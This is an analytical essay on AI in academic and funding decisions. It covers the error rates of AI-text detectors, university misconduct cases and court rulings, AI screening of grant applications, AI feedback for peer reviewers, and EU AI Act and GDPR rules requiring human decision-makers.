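P(AI-written | flagged) = (p × d) / (p × d + (1 − p) × f).

The share of a detector's flags that are wrong depends on how many of the essays AI wrote, even if the detector's error rates stay the same. For example, a detector might catch 90% of AI-written essays and wrongly flag 1% of the others. If AI wrote 100 of 1,000 essays, the detector flags 90 of those and 9 of the 900 human-written ones, so 9 of its 99 flags are wrong. If AI wrote only 20 of the 1,000, it flags 18 of those and about 10 of the 980 human-written ones, so about 10 of its 28 flags are wrong.

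| AI-written essays in 1,000 | Share of these caught | False-alarm rate | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 1% | 90 | 9 | 9% |
| 20 | 90% | 1% | 18 | 9.8 | 35% |
| 100 | 20% | 1% | 20 | 9 | 31% |
| 20 | 90% | 0.02% | 18 | 0.2 | 1% |

A university doesn't know which row of the table applies to it. *More than 50% of Australian university assignments used AI* (Jha, 2026) reports Turnitin's finding that 10% of Australian tertiary submissions between October 2025 and April 2026 were more than 80% AI-written. That figure would match the example with 100 essays, but it comes from the detector itself. It is also an average over courses that allow AI and those that forbid it, and AI-written essays may be much rarer in a small seminar where students discuss their drafts every week.

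A student's risk of a false alarm grows over the course of a degree. A student who submits eight essays a year, each with a 1% chance of a false alarm, has a 7.7% chance of at least one that year if the errors are independent. The errors probably aren't independent, because a writing style that sets off the detector once may do so again. A second flag against the same student is therefore weaker evidence than it seems.

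Even a correct flag shows only that AI produced some of the wording. Whether the student broke a rule depends on what AI use the course allowed, which the detector has no information about.

### Disproving a number

An investigator can check a plagiarism report by comparing the student's text with the source it may have been copied from. An AI-detector report gives no source, so the investigator can examine only the highlighted sentences. The University of Sydney's *False flags and broken trust*, citing work by Bassett and colleagues, warns that educators may then look for perfect grammar or formulaic phrasing to confirm the flag. Many honest essays have both. An educator who finds them seems to have independent evidence, but would not have thought them suspicious without the score.

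An investigator who starts without a detector score has to work out what is odd about the essay and what would explain it. Once a score of, say, 84% is on file, the investigator only has to decide whether the student has given a good enough reason to reject it, and the student has to supply the evidence.

Asking for drafts is reasonable, and careful universities do it, but a student who has none may still be innocent. Of the 28 flagged essays in the example, AI wrote 18 and students wrote 10. Suppose 8 of the 10 honest students can produce convincing drafts, while only 2 of the other 18 can fake them. The drafts are then very informative, but 2 of the 18 students left without convincing drafts are innocent. An investigator who treats missing drafts as proof will find both guilty.

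The *Casework note* from the Office of the Independent Adjudicator, the student ombudsman for England and Wales, puts the burden of proving misconduct on the higher education provider. The provider should tell the student which part of the work raised suspicion, share any detector report, and weigh the report against other evidence. That evidence can include notes and drafts, file metadata, earlier assignments, and a viva, an interview in which the student answers questions about the work.

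A viva can also be mishandled. In one case from the Office of the Independent Adjudicator's *AI and academic misconduct* (2025), a Turnitin flag led to a viva, and the provider decided the student did not understand the coursework well enough to have written it. The student replied that much time had passed since the submission. The ombudsman upheld the complaint, partly because the provider had not shared the evidence beforehand or asked how the student had worked on the assignment. In another of the ombudsman's cases, a panel claimed that an international student had admitted in a viva to translating and paraphrasing with AI, but the transcript showed that the student had only mentioned using Google to find synonyms.

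One advantage of comparing an essay with the student's earlier work is that the investigator can point to specific differences and the student can explain them. One panel made this comparison in the case of a student with autism, and also examined the essay's content. The Office of the Independent Adjudicator accepted that the panel had not relied only on the detector, but still upheld the student's complaint. The panel had not properly considered the student's planning notes, and the student had never received some of the evidence it relied on, so could not comment fairly on the comparison. When the provider reconsidered the case, it found no misconduct.

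Some universities keep the detector but try to limit its role. In *Turnitin’s AI writing detection tool*, the University of Melbourne calls it an error to assume that high scores automatically lead to allegations. The University of New England announced that it would switch the indicator off in February 2026. It no longer needs a score, since students may use AI freely in learning tasks and complete the assessments that certify their ability under controlled conditions. Supervised assessments take staff time, but they give an examiner direct evidence of what a student can do.

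### How well staff recognise AI text

Most teachers are bad at spotting AI-generated text without a detector. *Do teachers spot AI?* (2024) found in two experiments that neither 89 novice teachers nor 200 experienced ones could identify ChatGPT's texts among student essays. Scarfe and colleagues, cited in the University of Sydney's article, found that human markers failed to detect 94% of AI submissions.

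People who use AI a great deal are much better at recognising AI-written text. *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (2025) tested readers on nonfiction articles, some of them written by AI that had been told to sound human. According to *Beyond Detection* (2026), a majority vote of five experienced readers misjudged only 1 of 300 articles. Readers who rarely or never used language models did poorly but were confident in their answers. A misconduct officer might belong to either group, and usually can't put the decision to a vote with four colleagues.

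Training also helps people detect AI-generated text. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025), 254 Czech speakers read pairs of texts and chose which one a person had written. Those who were told immediately whether they were right became more accurate and better at recognising when they might be wrong. Choosing between two texts is easier than judging a single essay, but recognising uncertainty may be more useful than accuracy to a panel that has to decide whether its evidence is good enough.

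No published experiment appears to have compared how staff judge the same student essays with and without a detector's score. It is therefore unclear whether scores correct staff's poor unaided judgement or automation bias leads staff to accept the detector's errors. A university could test this by attaching some deliberately wrong scores to essays of known origin. The test should include essays written without AI that have high scores, because an ordinary sample might contain too few of them to show the harm to wrongly suspected students.

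### Detectors tested in 2025 and 2026

The best commercial detectors now rarely flag human writing. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, tested three of them on 1,992 human passages, from news articles to résumés, and on matching passages from each of four AI models. Pangram wrongly flagged at most 0.75% of human passages in any genre and none of the longest ones, and it missed at most 2% of AI passages. GPTZero and OriginalityAI wrongly flagged about 1% or less of medium and long human passages. An older open-source detector wrongly flagged 31% to 78% of human passages, depending on the genre. A lecturer who checks an essay with the first free tool they find may therefore get an unreliable result.

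These rates use a separate cutoff for each detector and genre, chosen using the test passages, which makes all the detectors look better than they are. Jabarian and Imas report that Pangram also did well with cutoffs set in advance. They recommend that an institution decide what false alarm rate it will tolerate, such as 0.5%, and then set the cutoff to match. Pangram was the only detector that met the 0.5% limit and still caught AI text reliably.

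Later tests mostly support the low false-alarm rates. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) reports very low rates for Pangram and GPTZero on admissions essays from before ChatGPT, which are closer to student coursework than news or novels are. The rates rose considerably when the label "mixed" also counted as AI use. In *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), the same two detectors made no errors on 200 human and 200 AI texts, but with only 200 human texts, they could still have a false-alarm rate of about 1.5%.

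Turnitin, the detector in the ACU case, has less evidence behind it. *Study finds detectors struggle to accurately identify amount of AI content* (Luckhurst, 2026) describes a test by Lucky Atamhenwan with 81 essays. Turnitin flagged none of the essays that people had written alone, but the sample was far too small to establish a false-alarm rate near 1%. It struggled with essays that were partly AI-written. According to Times Higher Education's *‘Inconsistent’ AI detection ‘should prompt assessment rethink’* (2026), it may overstate minor AI use and understate heavy use. A panel that sets a harsher penalty for a higher percentage could therefore give the harsher penalties to the wrong students.

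Much AI use is partial, and *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues, 2026) shows how detectors respond to it. The researchers had Gemini 3 Flash improve the prose of 642 published abstracts. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of the original abstracts from 2013–15, but after the AI edits, Pangram flagged 64% of them and GPTZero 38%. For abstracts from 2023–25, Pangram flagged 80% after editing and GPTZero 49%.

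Karr and colleagues treat such editing as a stand-in for permitted help and conclude that detectors punish honest students. But the instructions called for a rewrite that sounded more human, which goes well beyond correcting grammar. A flag is arguably correct if the question is whether AI produced the wording. It is a mistake only if a university takes it to mean that the student did not do the thinking. Students who rely on AI to polish their English as a second language are especially likely to suffer from that mistake.

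Karr and colleagues also ran the AI rewrites through a "humanizer", a program that disguises AI text. Neither detector then flagged more than 4% of them. Jabarian and Imas had found that Pangram could still detect AI text after a different humanizer had altered it, so the result depends on which detector and humanizer are used. Still, a student who openly had AI tidy an essay may be more likely to be flagged than one who had AI write it and then disguised the result.

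A further problem is that detectors can miss text from new AI models. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (Nakajima and Mizuno, 2026) reports a test in which 23 versions of AI models rewrote abstracts from a leading scientific journal. Pangram wrongly flagged 1 of 5,000 human abstracts, or 0.02%, but it missed 6.5% of the rewrites by GPT-5 and 79.8% of those by Muse-Glimmer, a recent model from Meta. At a false-alarm rate of 0.02%, only about 1% of flags would be wrong even if AI wrote just 20 of 1,000 essays. This is a strong argument for taking Pangram's flags seriously, at least on polished English abstracts. However, an unflagged essay may still come from a model that the detector often misses.

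Updating a detector does not fully solve this. Nakajima and Mizuno trained one detector for each of the 23 versions, each set to flag 1% of human abstracts. When a flag from any one detector was enough, the detectors together caught nearly all the AI rewrites but also flagged 11.9% of human abstracts. A single detector trained on all the versions wrongly flagged only 0.8% of human abstracts, but missed a third of the Muse-Glimmer rewrites. A university that buys a detector would therefore need new accuracy figures whenever a major AI model appears. The version of Pangram in this test was retired in September 2026, before the study came out.

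### What two courts required

Adelphi University in New York lost a case in which its only substantial evidence was a detector score. In November 2024, Orion Newby, a first-year student with autism, submitted a history essay that got a Turnitin score of 100%. His professor gave it zero and reported him. Newby denied using AI to write the essay and sent the results of two other detectors that had found no AI writing. The university's integrity officer recorded a violation and ordered him to attend a plagiarism workshop.

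The professor then emailed Newby that he had expected the integrity office to consider the file and make its own decision. Instead, he wrote, the system "defaults you as responsible unless you contest the claim again". In its notice, however, the office said that the professor had found Newby responsible. On appeal, the same integrity officer replied that a group of faculty had reviewed the case and found the evidence sufficient.

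In January 2026, the judge in *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ* (Marber, 2026) annulled the misconduct finding and ordered the university to clear Newby's record. The professor's email had undermined the accusation, and the university had ignored Newby's evidence, denied him an adviser and let the officer who made the decision handle the appeal. The judge did not forbid detector evidence, and even faulted Adelphi for not considering the other two detectors' results, which may have been no more reliable than Turnitin's. A panel that took all three results seriously would have had to explain why it believed one of them, and might have looked for other kinds of evidence.

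A few days later, the Minnesota Court of Appeals upheld the expulsion of Haishan Yang, a doctoral student at the University of Minnesota. *U of M expulsion over alleged AI cheating upheld on appeal* (Brown, 2026) reports that four faculty members suspected he had used AI in an exam that forbade it. One ran the questions through an AI program and found the answers comparable to Yang's. At a formal hearing, Yang had an advocate, presented evidence and questioned witnesses. The panel pointed to irrelevant sources, missing citations, inconsistent testimony and the graders' ability to recognise AI writing. It did not rely on detector evidence.

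The graders' ability is the weakest part of this evidence, because teachers have done badly in experiments and Brown mentions no test of these graders' accuracy. The comparison with AI answers is also hard to judge without knowing how closely honest students' answers would have matched them. According to Liebert Cassidy Whitmore's *Federal Court Upholds University’s Disciplinary Process in AI Misconduct Case*, Yang's advocate tried to challenge the comparison by generating new ChatGPT answers during the hearing, but the chair stopped this because the committee "does not create new evidence". Yang could still dispute specific sources, citations and statements, which a student cannot do when the evidence is only a percentage score.

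Both courts gave the universities considerable latitude. They asked whether each decision had a rational basis in the evidence and whether each university had followed fair procedures, but did not decide who had written the work. The Minnesota ruling therefore shows what a court will accept as adequate human judgement, but does not establish that the panel was right about Yang.

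## AI screening of research grant applications and AI help for reviewers

People decided whether Newby and Yang, the students in those two court cases, had cheated. In 2026, however, a British cybersecurity network called CRANE used AI to reject half of the applications for its research grants before anyone had read them. After protests, it agreed to review all the applications again.

### What CRANE told applicants

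CRANE is a network of academics funded by UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), Britain's main public research funder, through one of its research councils. In June 2026, CRANE invited proposals for pilot projects of up to nine months, with about £580,000 to distribute and at most £50,000 for each project.

In the call document, CRANE (2026) warned that it "may use AI tools in initial assessment of proposals". It added that reviewers would be accountable for their reviews and that an award panel would make the final ranking decisions. CRANE (2026) told applicants only that it might use AI in its evaluation, "subject to institutional limitations", in slides for an online briefing. Neither document named a tool or mentioned that AI could reject a proposal.

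CRANE could argue that it kept to this wording, since a panel can still make the final ranking of the remaining proposals. But applicants had good reason to expect that a reviewer would read each proposal, because nobody can be accountable for a review that no person wrote. Some applicants may also have been experts in this problem, since one of the call's suggested topics was how to avoid automation bias and keep "meaningful human control" when people work with AI.

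Times Higher Education's *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* (2026) reports that academics expressed dismay when the rejections became public. The University of Sheffield's *Can Large Language Models support research grant peer review?* lists press coverage, including a Research Professional article in which the funder defended its data security. Applicants had a right to ask about data security because their proposals were confidential, but keeping proposals secret does not ensure that a tool rejects the right ones.

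On 5 October, Times Higher Education's *Grant proposals rejected by ‘AI triage’ to be reassessed* (2026) reported that CRANE had committed to redoing the review. In early December, CRANE's *Calls and Funding* page still listed the call as closed, with no results from the reassessment. Projects were due to start between October and December, so the reassessment may also delay applicants whose proposals had passed the AI screening.

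The reassessment could show how well the AI sorted the proposals, provided that the new reviewers don't know which ones it rejected. Suppose CRANE makes 12 awards. If the AI sorted no better than chance, about six should go to proposals it had rejected. If only three do, the AI probably did better than chance, but luck alone would produce three or fewer about 7% of the time. CRANE would learn more by publishing the reviewers' scores for every proposal in both halves.

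### Why funders want to screen applications

Funders receive far more applications than they did before ChatGPT. Times Higher Education's *Research funders ‘flooded with AI-assisted applications’* (2026) describes an analysis of 12 funders around the world, where applications rose by an average of 57% between 2022 and 2025. If a funder's reviewers have no more time in total, a rise of 57% leaves them 36% less for each application.

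UKRI wants to cut its processing times by at least half by 2031. In September 2026, it announced eight measures, including initial triage by its own staff and, separately, AI-assisted assessment. It plans to begin the AI work with a retrospective trial that compares AI assessments of past applications with the decisions people made.

This is a much safer way to start than CRANE's, because the AI cannot cause anyone to lose a grant. It also gives UKRI human decisions on the applications that the AI would have rejected. But the trial will measure agreement with past decisions, which may have been wrong, and many past applicants wrote without AI. A model that could identify weak proposals in 2021 by their clumsy writing may be less accurate now that weak proposals are as fluent as strong ones.

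Funders can also reduce applications by limiting how many each university may submit. *The challenges of grant assessment reform* (Salmon, 2026) gives the example of a UKRI doctoral training award for which each organisation could lead only one bid. The university then chooses among its own researchers, and the funder never sees the rejected proposals. Salmon cites a review of peer review, which warned that universities may be less experienced at such selection and choose badly. Reviewers could therefore miss good proposals even before AI was used, although someone at the university had the chance to read them.

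Official advice on AI screening has an important gap. The Innovation and Research Caucus's *Using Artificial Intelligence in Evaluation* (2025) says that AI can make pre-screening and classifying applications more efficient, but advises funders not to use it for peer review or final funding decisions. This distinction works if pre-screening means checking that a proposal is within the word limit, but not if the tool can reject a proposal for being weak, because that rejection is the final funding decision for that applicant.

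UKRI funded the network that let AI reject half of the proposals, but UKRI's rules for individual reviewers were much stricter. In July 2026, UKRI's *Use of generative artificial intelligence in application preparation and assessment* barred reviewers and panellists from using generative AI for anything except improving the language of their reviews. They could not enter any part of an application into such a tool, even to summarise it. The policy covers UKRI's own funding opportunities, so it is debatable whether it applied to a network distributing money from a UKRI grant.

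### Rejection without a reader

If a tool gives a reviewer a poor recommendation, the reviewer can still read the proposal and disagree. Many won't, for the reasons McLaughlin and Spiess describe, but some will. Suppose a tool advises against 20 good proposals. If reviewers catch only a quarter of these errors, they save five proposals. If the tool instead rejects all 20 before review, even expert, careful reviewers can't save any.

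CRANE's panel also lost powers that the call document had given it. It was supposed to consider the balance of topics across the awards, and it could favour early-career researchers in a tie and ask for revisions. It could do none of this for proposals it never received. If the AI had rejected most of the proposals on robot security, the panel could not have restored the balance and might not have noticed the gap.

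People exercised discretion in CRANE's process when they chose to use the tool and let it reject proposals, but nobody exercised it over any individual proposal in the rejected half.

The "la Caixa" Foundation in Barcelona has tried a less drastic form of AI screening for biomedical research. *AI-assisted prescreening of biomedical research proposals* (Carbonell Cortés, Parra-Rojas and colleagues, 2024) describes an algorithm that looks for immature proposals and suggests that a human overseer remove them. In one round, according to *When AI rejects your grant proposal*, three AI models trained on past applications flagged 122 of 714 proposals as unlikely to win funding. Two human reviewers returned 46 of these to the competition and rejected the other 76. Specialists then reviewed the remaining 638 proposals, and 34 of them won funding.

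The reviewers therefore overrode 46 of the AI's suggested rejections, or 38%. Under a process like CRANE's, all of the suggested rejections would have stood. The AI was not necessarily wrong in all 46 cases, since only about 5% of the proposals that reached the specialists won funding. At that rate, 46 average proposals would have won two or three grants. The foundation could check how the specialists scored those 46 to see whether the overrides were worthwhile.

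The Spanish arrangement saves less time because people must check every flagged proposal, and they may anchor on the AI's negative assessment. But a person has considered every rejected proposal, as with GRADE at Texas.

### How well AI scores match reviewers' scores

Thelwall, Pride and colleagues (2026), in *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models*, tested whether AI could do this kind of sorting. They had six AI models score 2,267 recent applications to two UKRI research councils and compared the scores with those of the original reviewers and panel members. The best model, Gemma 3 27B, scored each application ten times with varied instructions.

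The comparison used rank correlation, which is 1 when two people put the applications in the same order and 0 when their orders are unrelated.

| Compared with | Gemma 3 27B | Another person in the same role |
|---|---|---|
| An individual reviewer | 0.19 | 0.24 |
| An individual panel member | 0.14 | 0.38 |

The AI predicted a reviewer's ranking almost as well as a second reviewer did, but only because reviewers agree so little with each other. Panel members agreed much more, perhaps partly because they usually work from the same reviews.

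These correlations imply that a funder that used a tool or a single reviewer to reject half its proposals would lose many that another reviewer ranks in the top half. Random rejection would throw out 50% of those top-half proposals. If scores follow a bell curve, a tool with a correlation of 0.19 would throw out about 44%, and a human reviewer working alone, with a correlation of 0.24, would throw out about 42%.

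So an AI model of this quality and a single human reviewer are both poor judges of which half to reject. UKRI's plan to test desk rejection by staff could lose nearly as many good proposals as AI screening would, if one person's opinion were enough to reject a large share of them. Funders normally ask several reviewers because their individual errors partly cancel out, which can't happen when a proposal is rejected on one opinion, whether from a person or an AI.

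Thelwall and colleagues suggest a more modest use, in which AI helps to identify the weakest proposals for quick rejection. If the tool in the example rejected only the bottom tenth, it would throw out about 7% of the reviewer's top half. That is a much smaller loss, but it saves much less work and is only slightly better than the 10% that a random choice would lose. They also suggest that AI could replace one of several reviewers or check for bias, and in both cases people would still read every proposal.

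The six models are small enough for a funder to run on its own computers, which helps keep proposals confidential. Stronger models, or the tool that CRANE used, may well sort proposals better, but a funder would have to test its own tool on its own applications to find out.

### Reading a sample of the rejected applications

A funder that uses a screening tool gets no feedback on the tool's wrong rejections. It eventually sees the disappointing results of a bad project it funds, but if it rejects a good proposal unread, the researcher may give up the idea or take it elsewhere. The funder's records then look the same as if the proposal had been hopeless. It can estimate how often this happens only by having people read some of the rejected proposals.

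Suppose a funder gets 4,000 applications and its AI screening tool rejects 2,000 of them. The funder picks some of the rejected applications at random, mixes them with those that passed and sends them all to reviewers without revealing which ones the tool rejected. The panel then decides which it would fund if money allowed.

| Rejected applications read | Number worth funding | Estimate for all 2,000 | 95% range |
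|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 to about 140 |
| 50 | 5 | 200 | about 70 to 440 |
| 200 | 20 | 200 | about 120 to 300 |

Reading a sample of 50 rejected proposals can reveal a serious problem, but it cannot show that the tool is safe. Even if the panel finds none worth funding, the tool may have rejected more than 100 good proposals. Reading 200 gives a much better estimate and still leaves 90% of the rejected proposals unread.

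In the last row, 90% of the tool's rejections were right. Most applications fail anyway, so even a poor tool can reach a figure like this. The funder also needs to know how many of the applications that passed were worth funding. If the panel would fund 15% of those, or 300, there were 500 good applications in all and the tool rejected 200 of them, or 40%. Rejecting half the pile at random would have lost 50%.

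The funder can get a better estimate from the same amount of reading by paying more attention to applications that only just failed. Suppose 500 of the 2,000 were close to the cut-off and 1,500 were far below it. Reviewers read 100 from each group and find 25 worth funding in the first and 5 in the second. The estimate is then

500 × 25/100 + 1,500 × 5/100 = 125 + 75 = 200.

The funder must weight the two groups this way because the sample contains too many near misses. Reviewers found 30 good applications in the 200 they read, or 15%, and applying that rate to the whole rejected pile would give an overestimate of 300.

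Checking only a sample of rejected proposals works badly for a small call. If a tool has rejected 50 proposals and reviewers find nothing worth funding in a random ten, as many as 11 of the 50 could still be good. Reading all 50 at an hour each would take 50 hours. A network of academics could share that work and finish it in a week, so the time saved by sampling hardly justifies leaving proposals unread.

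A sample also misses good proposals that both the panel and the tool undervalue. Trattner and LaRosa (2026), in *AI exposes what grant review really measures*, compare two researchers who study AI-driven news systems. One works on a widely used English-language system and already has data and preliminary results. The other works on a language with few speakers and no existing dataset. A panel could reasonably find the first project more feasible, but if it always does, the lack of earlier research on the smaller language will keep that language poorly studied.

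An AI trained on past awards would probably learn the same preference, so the sample would show no errors. To detect this, a funder would have to look at which subjects are repeatedly turned down. It could also fund a few rejected proposals by lottery and track their results, although a single project may take years to produce any.

### AI comments on reviewers' own drafts

AI can also help with peer review after a person has read the work and formed an opinion. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), an AI conference, tried this in 2025, when it received 11,603 papers. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (2025) describes the experiment, in which an AI system commented on more than 20,000 reviews.

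The organisers chose at random which reviews would get comments, and for some papers no review got any. When a reviewer in the comment group submitted a review, the AI looked for vague criticism, misunderstandings of the paper and unprofessional remarks. Other AI checks then tested its comments, and the system sent them only if they passed. The comments appeared about an hour after submission, and only the reviewer and the conference's programme chairs could see them. The reviewer knew that they came from an AI and could revise the review or ignore them. The AI could not change anything itself.

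For example, if a reviewer writes that "the experiments are weak", the AI could ask which comparison is missing, and the reviewer would have to work out what their objection is. If the reviewer complains that the paper never tests a second dataset, the AI could point to the page where it does. This gives the reviewer evidence they had overlooked, and because they have already formed a first opinion, the AI can't anchor it.

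About 27% of the reviewers who got comments from the AI revised their reviews, and together they adopted more than 12,000 of its suggestions. Those who revised added an average of 80 words. Researchers who did not know which version was which found the revised reviews more informative. Reviewers assigned to get comments also had longer discussions with the papers' authors.

The other reviewers may have ignored the comments because the advice was bad or because they were busy. The extra 80 words also cannot be attributed entirely to the AI, since reviewers who choose to revise are probably more conscientious than the rest. The longer discussions are stronger evidence because that finding comes from comparing groups that the organisers formed at random.

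The comments made no significant difference to the share of papers that the conference accepted, which is reassuring for anyone worried that AI will quietly take over the decisions. But the experiment also gives no evidence that decisions improved, and the conference may have accepted just as many of the wrong papers as before. Authors did get more useful reviews, which helps them even when their paper is rejected.

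A grant funder could copy this design, but UKRI's policy in July 2026 did not allow its reviewers to use such a tool. To spot a reviewer's misunderstanding, the AI needs the proposal as well as the review. Grant proposals are confidential, whereas ICLR publishes its submissions, so a funder would need a secure system. But a funder that lets AI screen proposals needs one too, and screening helps its reviewers much less.

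### AI reviews that beat the best human ones

Gary King and Steven Worthington of Harvard University compared AI reviews with those of well-paid experts and concluded that, by November 2026, AI could write better ones, as Jones (2026) reports in *AI Article Review 'Better Than Humans at Their Best'*. They had expected to find a good case for human reviewing. Their institute runs rapidPeer, a service that pays academics to review colleagues' drafts before journal submission. Editors of major journals had told the pair that its reviews were among the best they had seen.

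King and Worthington had Anthropic's Claude Opus write an equivalent for each of 134 human reviews of 124 papers submitted between 2019 and 2026. The papers ranged from statistical analyses to purely qualitative studies. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then judged the pairs, using rapidPeer's own criteria for a good review, and preferred the AI's review every time. The AI's reviews also had higher average ratings in all seven areas assessed: sources, weaknesses, methods, theory and idea, framing, communication, and figures and tables.

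An AI judge may favour AI writing, even from another company's model. King and Worthington therefore asked three former editors of leading journals to judge ten of the pairs, chosen at random. The editors preferred the AI's review 87% of the time, which would be 26 of 30 judgements if each editor judged all ten pairs. Ten pairs are too few for a precise figure, and the AI judge's 100% may be somewhat too high, but an AI's bias towards AI writing can't easily explain the editors' preference.

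This result weakens the argument that people must write reviews because only they can write them well. A funder or journal that wants the best criticism should now get an AI review, whatever else it does. King also expects large time savings and imagines a review process that takes a week and a half.

The comparison did not test whether AI makes better decisions. Authors use a rapidPeer review to improve a draft, and they can ignore any comment that seems wrong. But if a grant panel relies on a mistaken comment, it may turn down a good project, and the applicant may have no chance to reply. AI can also be better at criticising work than at grading it, as in Mahinpei and colleagues' study of mathematical proofs.

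Even if an AI could rank proposals perfectly by quality, the panel would still have to make choices, such as how much weight to give the balance of topics. A good review gives the panel better evidence for these choices, but it does not determine who should make them or who should be accountable to rejected applicants.

The Harvard result therefore does not require a funder to choose between AI reviews and human decisions. Reviewers could read each proposal and record a score, then read an AI review and say whether it changed their minds. A funder could provide the AI reviews for a random half of its proposals and compare the panel's decisions with a later assessment by independent experts. That would test whether better reviews lead to better decisions, which neither the ICLR experiment nor the Harvard comparison has shown.

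## Laws that require a human to decide

The law limits how much of a decision universities in the European Union and Britain can leave to software. The EU's AI Act will require the makers of certain AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them. Data protection law in both places adds conditions when no person plays a real part in a decision. Much of this rests on the hope that people will catch the software's errors, but the evidence that they do is poor. A better reason to keep human decision-makers is that students can appeal to them.

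### University uses on the high-risk list

The AI Act allows high-risk systems but sets requirements for them, including accuracy and human oversight. Its list of high-risk uses, Annex III, has four entries for education:

- deciding on admission, or assigning people to institutions and programmes
- evaluating what students have learned
- assessing what level of education a person should receive or can enter
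- monitoring students and detecting forbidden behaviour during tests

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain which systems count as high-risk. The Commission took comments on the draft until 23 July, so the final version may differ. Most of the tools described so far come from the United States or Britain, but the draft indicates how the Act would treat similar tools in the EU.

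| Tool | High-risk under the draft? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| AI that scores applicants or their essays for admission | Yes | It evaluates applicants |
| AI that proposes marks counting towards a final grade | Yes | It evaluates learning outcomes |
| AI comments that have no effect on marks | No | They support learning |
| Software that tracks students' progress for their teachers | Generally no | It supports learning and makes no final decision |
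| AI that recommends a beginner or advanced course to staff | Yes | It assesses the right level of education |
| AI that watches students during an exam | Yes | It detects forbidden behaviour in a test |
| A plagiarism check on an essay written at home | No | Nobody is monitoring a test |

Whether a program is high-risk can depend on how it is used. FeedbackWriter's comments on economics essays would fall outside the high-risk list if they only helped students revise. But teaching assistants also used its judgements to set scores, which would make the program high-risk if those scores counted towards the final grade.

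The last row is the least satisfactory. The draft does not name AI-text detectors, but its reasoning about plagiarism checks seems to exclude them too. If so, none of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems would apply when a university opens a misconduct case because of a detector's percentage, even though a false accusation can harm a student more than a mark that is slightly too low.

### What overseers must be able to do

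Article 14 of the Act deals with human oversight. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the text as of July 2026, the provider must supply a high-risk system in a way that enables its overseers to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for faults
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
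- interrupt the system or stop it safely

The provider builds some of these measures into the system and identifies others for the university to carry out. For example, a marking tool might display its known error rates, and the university might train its lecturers and give them time to read the essays.

The article requires that people be able to oversee a system "effectively", but sets no measure of success. A lecturer who has completed a course on automation bias and has an override button can still accept a wrong mark. Being wary of AI may not help much either. The Greek teachers who deferred to an AI's harsh marks, on average, disliked the idea of AI marking.

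These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation known as the Digital Omnibus on AI moved the date for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, gives as one reason the delay in preparing technical standards for high-risk systems, for which the European standards bodies had missed two deadlines. The law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* confirms that the postponement includes education, and mentions a grace period for some existing systems. A university buying an admissions tool in December 2026 can therefore ask the vendor to meet Article 14, but the Act does not yet require the vendor to do so.

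### A tool that only ranks applicants

Under the draft guidelines, a tool that only ranks applicants would still be subject to these rules, even if admissions officers read the files and make every decision. Article 6(3) exempts some systems that would otherwise be high-risk, if they pose no significant risk of harm. The European Commission's *Article 6* sets out four conditions, of which a system must meet at least one, and the ranking tool would meet none.

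| Condition | What could qualify | Why the ranking tool does not |
|---|---|---|
| It performs a narrow procedural task | Sorting applications into undergraduate and graduate | A ranking involves a judgement about applicants |
| It improves the result of completed human work | Checking a finished exam paper for ambiguous wording | Officers have not assessed the applicants yet |
| It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them | Reviewing admissions decisions after the committee has made them | It influences decisions still to come |
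| It performs a preparatory task | Indexing or translating applicants' documents | It evaluates the particular applicant |

The tool would also be high-risk because it profiles people. A listed system that does this is always high-risk, even if it meets one of the four conditions. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their likely performance, as a model does when it ranks applicants by predicted success.

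The European Commission states that a provider cannot exempt a system simply by requiring human involvement. The provider also cannot split the tool into a part that extracts grades and a part that ranks applicants, then claim that the first is merely procedural, if the two parts together materially influence decisions.

This strictness is sensible because the order in which officers read files can affect who gets in, even if the tool never recommends rejecting anyone. If the vendor could avoid the rules by calling the ranking preparatory, the Act would not cover one of the main ways software narrows what staff consider.

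Simple calculations are harder to classify. The draft exempts software that averages a student's grades using set weights, because teachers have already made the judgements. A program that lists applicants by that average is similar, but it also produces a ranking. Its exemption might depend on whether the university chose the formula or a model learned it from past admissions.

Another of the draft's examples is difficult to defend. An exam supervisor who suspects a student of cheating uses an AI to confirm or reject the suspicion. The AI analyses the student's typing and mouse movements and classifies them as consistent with cheating. The Commission treats this as improving completed human work, so the system would be exempt. But the supervisor has only a suspicion, and that result could turn it into a formal investigation. Evaluating a student's behaviour also looks a lot like profiling,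 which would rule out the exemption.

### When a score is already a decision

Since the AI Act's high-risk rules do not apply yet, the main protection for students in the EU is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A university may not be able to avoid Article 22 just by having an officer sign every rejection.

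*OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a judgment of the EU's Court of Justice, makes that much less certain. A lender refused a loan to a German woman, called OQ in the case, after the credit agency SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held. It told her her credit score and outlined its method, but withheld the details as a trade secret. It also argued that its clients made the actual decisions.

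The court examined whether there was a decision, whether it was based solely on automated processing, and whether it had legal or similarly significant effects. It read "decision" broadly enough to include the score, which was calculated automatically. The effect was significant because lenders drew "strongly" on the score, and a bank refused a loan "in almost all cases" where it was too low. Producing the score was therefore itself an automated decision.

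The court was also worried about a gap in the law. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, a person refused a loan would have nobody to ask about the logic behind the score, because SCHUFA would not have to explain it and the bank generally would not know it.

Under the ruling, producing such a score is prohibited unless the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. If it relies on a contract or consent, the person must at least be able to obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

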